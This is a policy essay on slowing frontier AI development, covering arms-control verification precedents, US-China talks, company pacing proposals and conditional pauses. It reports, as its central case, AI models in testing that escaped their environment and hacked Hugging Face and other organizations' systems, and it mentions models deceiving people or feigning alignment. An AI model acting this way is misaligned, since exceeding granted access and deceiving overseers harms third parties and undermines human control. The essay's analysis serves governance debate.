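The plan gives no dates. Its main advantage is that governments can do much of the slow technical work before they accept any limit. Each successful stage also gives them evidence about whether the other side keeps its word. But governments could stay at the second stage indefinitely, exchanging reports while their companies race, and a country could use the disclosures to learn about its rival before leaving.

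### What arms control took

Technical work on verification can begin long before formal negotiations, as it did for the ban on nuclear testing. In 1976, disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to work out how countries could pool seismic data to detect underground explosions. The group kept working during years when governments were not negotiating a complete ban, and it ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature less than three years later, in September 1996, 20 years after the group was set up.

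Much of the 20 years was spent waiting for the Cold War to end rather than for seismology to catch up, and the treaty has still not entered into force. But when political leaders were ready, negotiators could start from a monitoring system that scientists from many countries had already tried out together. The United States and China could set up a similar group on AI chips without agreeing on any limits.

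The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate. A working group began formal discussions in 1980, countries began signing the finished treaty in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Most of the delay after signing came from waiting for 65 countries to ratify. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors, so inspections could start within weeks of the treaty taking effect. They began in June 1997, four years and five months after the signing.

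Inspections can begin much faster when only two countries have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in December 1987, and inspectors were visiting missile sites by July 1988. But the talks had begun in 1981 and had broken down for more than a year. Verification was also easier than it would be for AI, because inspectors were counting large missiles that armies owned. Private companies own most AI chips, and the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work.

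Chemical plants are closer to data centers in that respect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. An AI agreement would need the same right. According to Scher, no country has ever used it. Perhaps none has needed to, but countries may also hesitate because accusing another country of cheating is a serious diplomatic step, and a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. MIRI's draft relies on the same kind of inspection to find hidden data centers. If countries were as reluctant to ask for one, weeks or months of warning time could pass while officials looked for more evidence.

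### What exists in December 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals by researchers for international agreements, one of which contains about a hundred separate measures. Governments have done much less. Measured against MIRI's plan, the United States and China are partway through the first stage and have agreed on one element of the second.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents when Xi visited Washington in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also established a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

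ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of their AI dialogue. Both promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions limits or inspections. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

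The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, so it would do little to support a compute cap.

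The two governments were far apart on broader rules at Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had already told the UN in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and was leading China "by a lot". A government that expects to win has less reason to accept a cap. In Gan's model, however, a larger lead makes an agreement safer for the leader, because the follower needs longer to catch up after cheating. The best time for the United States to negotiate may therefore be while its lead is large, even though it feels least need to then.

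The UN has moved steadily but slowly. It began with an advisory body in 2023, then founded a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The dialogue first met in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. A former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, who helped create the panel and the dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that governments could next review the two bodies' powers in 2027 or 2028.

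Smaller groups can act sooner. Stokel-Walker gives the example of France, Spain and the UN children's agency UNICEF, which formed a coalition on child safety, and suggests that the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries, could pressure AI companies. But China belongs to neither, so a joint compute cap would still depend on talks between the US and China.

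## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 change, and how fast?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had gone rogue and hacked into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. A bill followed within two days, a letter from more than a thousand AI company employees within a week, and a voluntary accord at the White House within ten weeks. As of December 5, 137 days after the disclosure, there appeared to be no new binding limit on training or releasing AI models in the United States.

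| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill |
| July 28 | 7 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Statement |
| By September 10 | 51 or fewer | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Statement |
| September 12 | 53 | Amodei's first essay, with a promise to admit outside evaluators | Statement and voluntary commitment |
| September 23 | 64 | Sanders-Casar bill | Bill |
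| September 29 | 70 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| November 3 | 105 | Democratic victory in both houses of Congress | Election |
| November 30 | 132 | Amodei's second essay, with a 14-day wait at Anthropic | Statement and voluntary commitment |

### What was ready before July

The Kill Switch Act came so quickly because its sponsors had a draft by July 13, three days before Hugging Face reported the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). Both sponsors had also written AI bills earlier in the year. Ted Lieu introduced a broad package with the Republican Jay Obernolte in April (PYMNTS, *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill*, 2026), and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

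*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the Kill Switch Act: the Hugging Face incident and the June suspension of Anthropic's models, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Only the suspension had happened by July 13, so it better explains why the sponsors wrote the bill. The incident gave them a vivid example and a week of press interest in the bill.

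The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and the letter doesn't name a trigger, choose a measure, or mention Hugging Face. Their stated worry is that companies may soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control.

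The letter was probably also in preparation before the disclosure. Anthropic had called on June 4 for an option to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Two rival companies would have had to move unusually fast to agree on a text and endorse it within a week.

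Support for the letter varied by company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* relays a count made on the evening the letter came out. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, which already favored the idea. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

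The letter's modest request probably helped it attract signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft and wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

Other parts of a restriction were much further from ready. In June, reviewers of a proposed federal framework found that its tests and audits relied on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Developing the methods and certifying the assessors would take several years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An alarmed Congress could pass a finished draft in days, but training assessors would take much longer.

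### September: the companies agree and the president objects

The White House first responded to the incident cautiously. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Meta reported a testing incident of its own in August, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. On August 6, Lieu argued that these hacks made it urgent to pass his bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

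In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew attention back to the subject by resigning with a dire public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. By September 10, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people with knowledge of the talks said the resignation was a large part of the reason, according to LaCasse (2026). The talks soon stalled.

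On September 12, Dario Amodei went further than the July letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident. It hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

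Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. Now researchers had plenty to study, he said, and even a year or two more could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
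2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It could do so quickly because suitable evaluators already existed, such as METR, which tests frontier models. The evaluators had begun work by the end of November. The second step was harder because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on limits, so Amodei said some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

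Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed the essay within hours, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

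Parekh writes that the Trump administration called the warnings a hoax, and Trump rejected global AI regulation at the United Nations later that month. On September 29, however, he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

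- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use;
- an internal team that confirms the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which is probably why both Amodei and Huang could sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. The accord's text is consistent with both views because it leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law.

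### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January, although AI was not among the issues voters ranked highest. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress and that some senators want a special committee on AI. He expects Congress to move slowly. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

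The new majority could act sooner through hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's consent. These could help legislators prepare a restriction, since a subpoena can force a company to hand over private test results and incident records.

Frontier safety may not be the top priority in the Senate Democrats' bill. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centers won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. If those races influence members of Congress, rules for data centers could compete with rules for frontier models for space in the bill.

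Legislators also still disagree about state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), written in October for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to a proposal from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. Londono argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the varying state rules. In most areas, Amodei instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

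### The second essay

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release;
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, with a power to block both releases and training;
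- outside evaluators inside the companies, on the model of bank supervisors;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one;
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment of a model unless its safety and security have kept up.

The capability thresholds are a conditional restriction, and the essay proposes much more than Anthropic had requested in June. The company's earlier framework would have let the government block or delay the deployment of dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). The new framework would also let an agency stop a training run. Amodei still thinks a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

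Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and is holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Parekh, Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

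The proposed legal wait might give researchers less time than Amodei hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits themselves, presumably because each new generation of AI has to wait again, but they are still small because researchers can keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had said that as little as one year could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait gives researchers only about a third of that.

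OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The two companies had moved closer on whether to slow down, but not on who could enforce a slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

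### What was binding by early December

None of the bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and the Sanders-Casar bill had poor prospects. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump signed an order on the day of the accord that binds federal agencies, but it only requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

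On August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. This power is important, but the timing was a coincidence because legislators had set the date two years earlier.

The companies' own decisions had the most immediate effect on training. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company later disclosed that it had also paused training its most capable models in September. These pauses and Anthropic's delay interrupted frontier work without any new law or agency, but each company can end its own pause whenever it likes. In February, Anthropic had already dropped one commitment to pause that its competitors had not matched.

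Legislatures acted faster after several earlier shocks. President Biden signed a gun law 32 days after the Uvalde shooting, Congress created the TSA 69 days after September 11, and Germany's parliament voted to close its reactors 111 days after Fukushima. But Congress took 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, so the 137 days since the Hugging Face incident are too few to conclude that it will produce no law.

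The three faster laws had advantages that AI legislation lacked. Each followed a disaster that had killed people or forced them from their homes, and each had the support of the head of government. The Hugging Face incident did little visible harm, and the president opposed new rules. The election also left Congress little time. Preparation helped supporters introduce the Kill Switch Act within two days but was not enough to win it a majority.

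### How much did the incident cause?

Other developments in these months could explain the same events. AI progress sped up, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and an election was approaching. Two US-China summits also gave Trump reasons of his own to discuss AI safety. Some of the people who called for slowing down after July had already been doing so.

The incident's influence is clearest in the White House Accord. In its first layer, companies are asked to make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just admitted that their models had done this. The government's clashes with Anthropic and OpenAI in June might have led to a similar accord even without the incident, but it would probably have included less about escaped models.

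Altman's behavior is also good evidence that the incident had an effect. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of accelerating AI, and in June his company had stopped short of supporting a slowdown. He said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he then paused training, which is costly. Before the hack, Mowshowitz would have opposed using the available tools to force laboratories to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models.

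Amodei's case is less clear. In June he had already supported an option to pause, and when he explained in September why he wanted a slowdown, he listed faster AI progress before the incident. That acceleration would have continued even if no model had escaped. The incident may mostly have affected how he argued for a slowdown and how willing his competitors were to agree in public.

The effect was weakest in Congress and among the public. Lieu and Moran would probably have introduced the Kill Switch Act that summer anyway. Coxon's resignation did more than the incident to prompt the Senate talks, but the incident may have contributed, since a warning from inside Anthropic was easier to believe after three companies had lost control of models during tests. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly barely changed in the week after the disclosure.

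These comparisons suggest that the incident led AI companies to agree publicly sooner, perhaps by months, but did little to shorten the time needed to make a law. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe what would have happened that summer without the incident.

### Do the proposals serve the companies?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers had already written in the letter that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A company that stopped could lose its customers and researchers to rivals that kept going. This explains why a company might want everyone to slow down together, but it doesn't show that the rules that company proposes are fair.

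Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had, at a time when it was ahead. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

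Karpf mainly criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and regulators can impose large fines. An evaluator whom a company invites in has neither advantage, and may hope to get a much better-paid job there later. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes a critic of METR who thinks it has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

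The November essay partly answers him. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and give an agency power over training, which the agency could use against Anthropic. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for any of this. The rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares smaller developers at least until they catch up.

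Anthropic may still gain from the rules if it expects to meet them more easily than its rivals. Its delays did not obviously hurt it financially either, since its share price was up about 8 percent in early trading the day it announced them. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Amodei openly argues that good safety practices help Anthropic recruit and that competitors copy them for the same reason, which would make self-interest part of how these practices spread.

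A company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good. Motives matter more for commitments the company can revoke, because it may drop them when its interests change. In early December 2026, these commitments included Anthropic's 14-day wait, its delayed training run and the evaluators' access to its offices.

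## Should a restriction wait for a trigger at all?

A restriction that takes effect only after a trigger is easier to agree on, and it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. But nobody can reliably predict when an AI model will become dangerous, so the trigger may come too late. Governments can reduce that risk by preparing early, though preparation won't help if nobody recognizes that a model is dangerous until after a developer has trained it.

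### The case for conditions

In 2023 a group of forecasters, researchers and activists who all considered AI dangerous debated whether to pause it. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organizers could find nobody to defend the simple six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested that spring. One participant, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory, preferred a conditional pause, in which developers would have to stop once a model did well enough on standard tests of dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers. They could continue after showing that the model would not cause the harm being tested for.

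Such a pause should meet less opposition because no company has to stop anything it is already doing. Most people also accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so the remaining disagreement is over which systems are that dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer whose model has a certain ability must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model until it does. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is advising someone on how to produce and release a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the line if, with its advice, that person would have, say, a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding.

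People who think such a model is imminent can expect the commitment to bring real protections soon. People who think it is decades away can expect to pay for little more than tests. In 2023 Karnofsky himself would have paused AI development worldwide if everyone had shared his view of the risk, and he supported conditions partly because so many people didn't. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

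A late pause may also be more useful to safety researchers, who learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. *Pause For Thought* calls a pause timed this way "surgical". If Western developers were about to build a dangerous model and Chinese developers were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years and still be ahead. But whoever timed the pause would have to know how close the danger was and how large the lead was.

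In September 2024, Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write tested if-then commitments into law in about two years. By then, sixteen developers had agreed at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds companies have since published are still largely qualitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's policy for halting development only after a model passes the critical threshold, when the dangerous model already exists. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei has since proposed putting capability thresholds into law, but Congress has not done so, and Karnofsky's timetable now looks too optimistic.

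People may also get used to dangers that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI models deceived people or pretended to be aligned with human aims. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. Conditions are easy to pick in hindsight, and nobody had made this promise. Still, many people in 2023 would probably have called for a halt if a model had escaped its test environment and hacked other companies. When this happened in July 2026, OpenAI paused training for a time, but no rule required it to.

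### The case against waiting

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues against delaying a pause. It says researchers cannot reliably predict when models will develop dangerous abilities, so limits need a wide margin. It also says developers must stop before they have trained a dangerous model, because a finished model is much harder to control.

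Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that it is easier to restrict the training of a frontier model than its use once trained. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors enforcing a restriction on training have to watch a limited number of large data centers, while a restriction on use would require them to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

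Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The table shows most of them.

| Could governments reverse it? | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Yes | Chip owners can evade monitoring; AI companies have too much political influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| With difficulty | Chips have spread too widely to track; developers can train models across many small sites; society depends on AI |
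| Almost impossible | Training methods have become far more efficient; a new kind of AI needs much less computing power; someone has trained or released a catastrophically dangerous model |

More efficient training could undermine a compute cap within years. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. MIRI's draft allows at most 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Suppose that a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. Developers could train an equally capable one just as quickly on 16 chips after about six years at the slower rate, or about 19 months at the faster rate. Memory limits would probably make both times longer.

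Barnett thinks governments can still keep their options open with fairly little sacrifice if they act soon. For example, a country could track chips while waiting for a trigger to justify a halt. Preventing training methods from improving would take a larger sacrifice, because it means restricting research now, which is a large part of what a pause would do. Governments that choose to wait therefore have to accept more efficient training and lower their compute thresholds as it spreads.

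In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI argues that the longer governments wait, the more people will invest in AI and the more money will go into lobbying against restrictions. PauseAI was probably right about the money, since one political fund opposed to AI regulation raised $125 million in 2025. It also expected more people to conclude that a pause is impossible, but some influential people have become more open to slowing AI development. After the July incident, according to Axios, Altman said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". By September, the heads of several leading companies had endorsed slowing down.

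A conditional promise can also be an excuse for doing nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that defenders of the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. A politician could similarly promise to halt AI if evidence of danger appeared, but never fund anyone to look for it. The paper argues that governments should make finding that evidence their first regulatory goal. A conditional restriction with a funded testing agency would be much harder to use as an excuse than a promise alone.

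Others think it is already too late. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that even a narrow, conditional slowdown would fail because rivals don't trust each other. Washington would not accept a freeze it could not verify, and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. Within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced ones for a Huawei phone. Amir would rather work on rules that help each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force.

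Amir probably overstates how hard AI is to inspect. Phone chips are weak evidence about the supply of chips for frontier training, and most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers. Distrust would also undermine an immediate pause, so his argument is no reason to prefer a pause to a conditional restriction.

An immediate pause also needs a condition for lifting it. PauseAI would let development resume once people can build provably safe AI, and MIRI's draft suggests waiting for a years-long record of success in alignment research. Judging whether such conditions are met is at least as hard as judging whether AI is dangerous. If the evidence is unclear, development continues under a conditional restriction but remains stopped under an immediate pause. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether it seems worse to continue dangerous development or to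 stop safe development.

### Does early campaigning build support or use up credibility?

A campaign that starts years before any harm has time to build a coalition, but people may stop listening if the harm doesn't come. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* suggests that warnings can work on people who have little experience of a risk, but that the effect may fade after many safe experiences. This is a problem for AI campaigners, since most people's everyday experience of AI is harmless.

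Authorities can also lose trust by staying silent. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that repeated false alarms about volcanoes make people less willing to respond, while missed eruptions can badly damage trust in institutions. People later judged one evacuation in 1976–77 justified even though no major eruption followed, but failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. Fear of another false alarm can still slow officials down, as it may have done at WHO over Ebola in 2014.

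Campaigners for AI restrictions had a small test of their credibility in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a big step toward human-level AI. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to a set of MIT Technology Review interviews, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI: "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Ten months later, the same administration forced two Anthropic models offline because it considered them a security risk. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed over that period. The setback seems to have been brief, and the officials who declared it were already skeptical of regulation. But AI soon began advancing quickly again, so the episode is weak evidence of how ten uneventful years would affect the campaigners' credibility.

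Listeners should sometimes ignore even an honest warning. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, another LessWrong post, describes a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as raising the alarm, so he should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. For his neighbors, an attack is only 10 times as bad as responding, so they should come only if the chance is above 10 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, he should call even though they should stay home. Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone may face the same problem with legislators who worry more about lost jobs or votes.

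Warnings can also make a technology more attractive. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames exaggerated claims about AI's power for making governments want it. PauseAI finds it reassuring that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Such warnings may therefore have helped start both the race to build AI and the campaign to slow it.

Conditional proposals should damage campaigners' credibility less than predictions do. A campaigner who asks developers to stop *if* a model passes a certain test hasn't predicted when that will happen, so a year in which no model passes doesn't prove the campaigner wrong. But the anonymous researcher in the 2023 debate doubted that a mass campaign could communicate a condition. The researcher expected the public to demand an immediate pause, companies to work on looking safe, and legislators to become deadlocked.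 The prediction about the public has held up fairly well, since the best-known public statement of 2025 called for an immediate ban.

### Do standing powers invite abuse?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The exact figure is uncertain, since an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59 percent using data on the same number of countries and the same years. That version compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Some governments do exploit emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

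A power to halt AI training is much narrower than a state of emergency, since it doesn't let a president postpone elections or jail critics. A government is more likely to abuse it by punishing one company or helping another. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 raised suspicions of this.

The permanent enforcement system may be a bigger threat than the order itself. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism undermines democracy mainly by speeding up state growth and corroding politics, and less through emergency powers. An AI agreement could similarly leave governments with new ways to monitor data centers and track researchers. In its draft, MIRI accepts that governments could misuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people might control superintelligence.

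The usual safeguards differ in how much they slow a government down:

- **Expiry dates** cause no delay at the start. The rules that closed England's pubs would have lapsed without Parliament's approval, but they still took effect within a day. The cost comes later, because a company could stall until the power ran out, or a divided legislature could let a necessary halt lapse.
- **Court review** causes no delay if it comes after the order. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach. But the order of June 2026 lasted only 18 days, so a court would have to move very quickly to be of use to the company. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect companies better but add to the activation time.
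- **Narrow conditions** make it harder to invent a pretext, but they can cost the most time. Officials first have to establish that the condition is met, and a new kind of danger may not fit it.

For a danger that could develop within weeks, it seems best to let an agency act first, then have a court review the order promptly and the legislature vote on whether to extend it. A company might lose a few weeks of work to a bad order, but no government could keep one in force for long without defending it. These checks would do less to limit the monitoring, which has to run all the time and needs its own rules on who may see the data.

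### The best argument for not slowing down

Opponents of restrictions can argue that delay kills people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises average life expectancy when

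(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

That model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make it safer, the best delay is usually under ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low.

A short delay is easier to justify. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points would save more living people than would die during the delay.

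Bostrom argues mainly against pausing early or for decades. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until AI reaches roughly human level and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is close to a conditional pause. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Two participants in the 2023 debate gave reasons to expect such harm. Nora Belrose thought that the least careful researchers would join laboratories based in countries without a pause, in some cases working remotely. Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that had become permanent and to rules so strict that hardly anyone built nuclear plants for decades.

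Another argument is that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a warning quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The paper's own model suggests that a moratorium can be in a country's interest under some conditions, which depend on how capable each side is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the outcome is. According to the paper, few of those conditions seem to hold today.

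### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

David Manheim, who also took part in the 2023 debate, thought afterward that most of the disagreements were about predictions, not values. People who expected researchers to make AI safe opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

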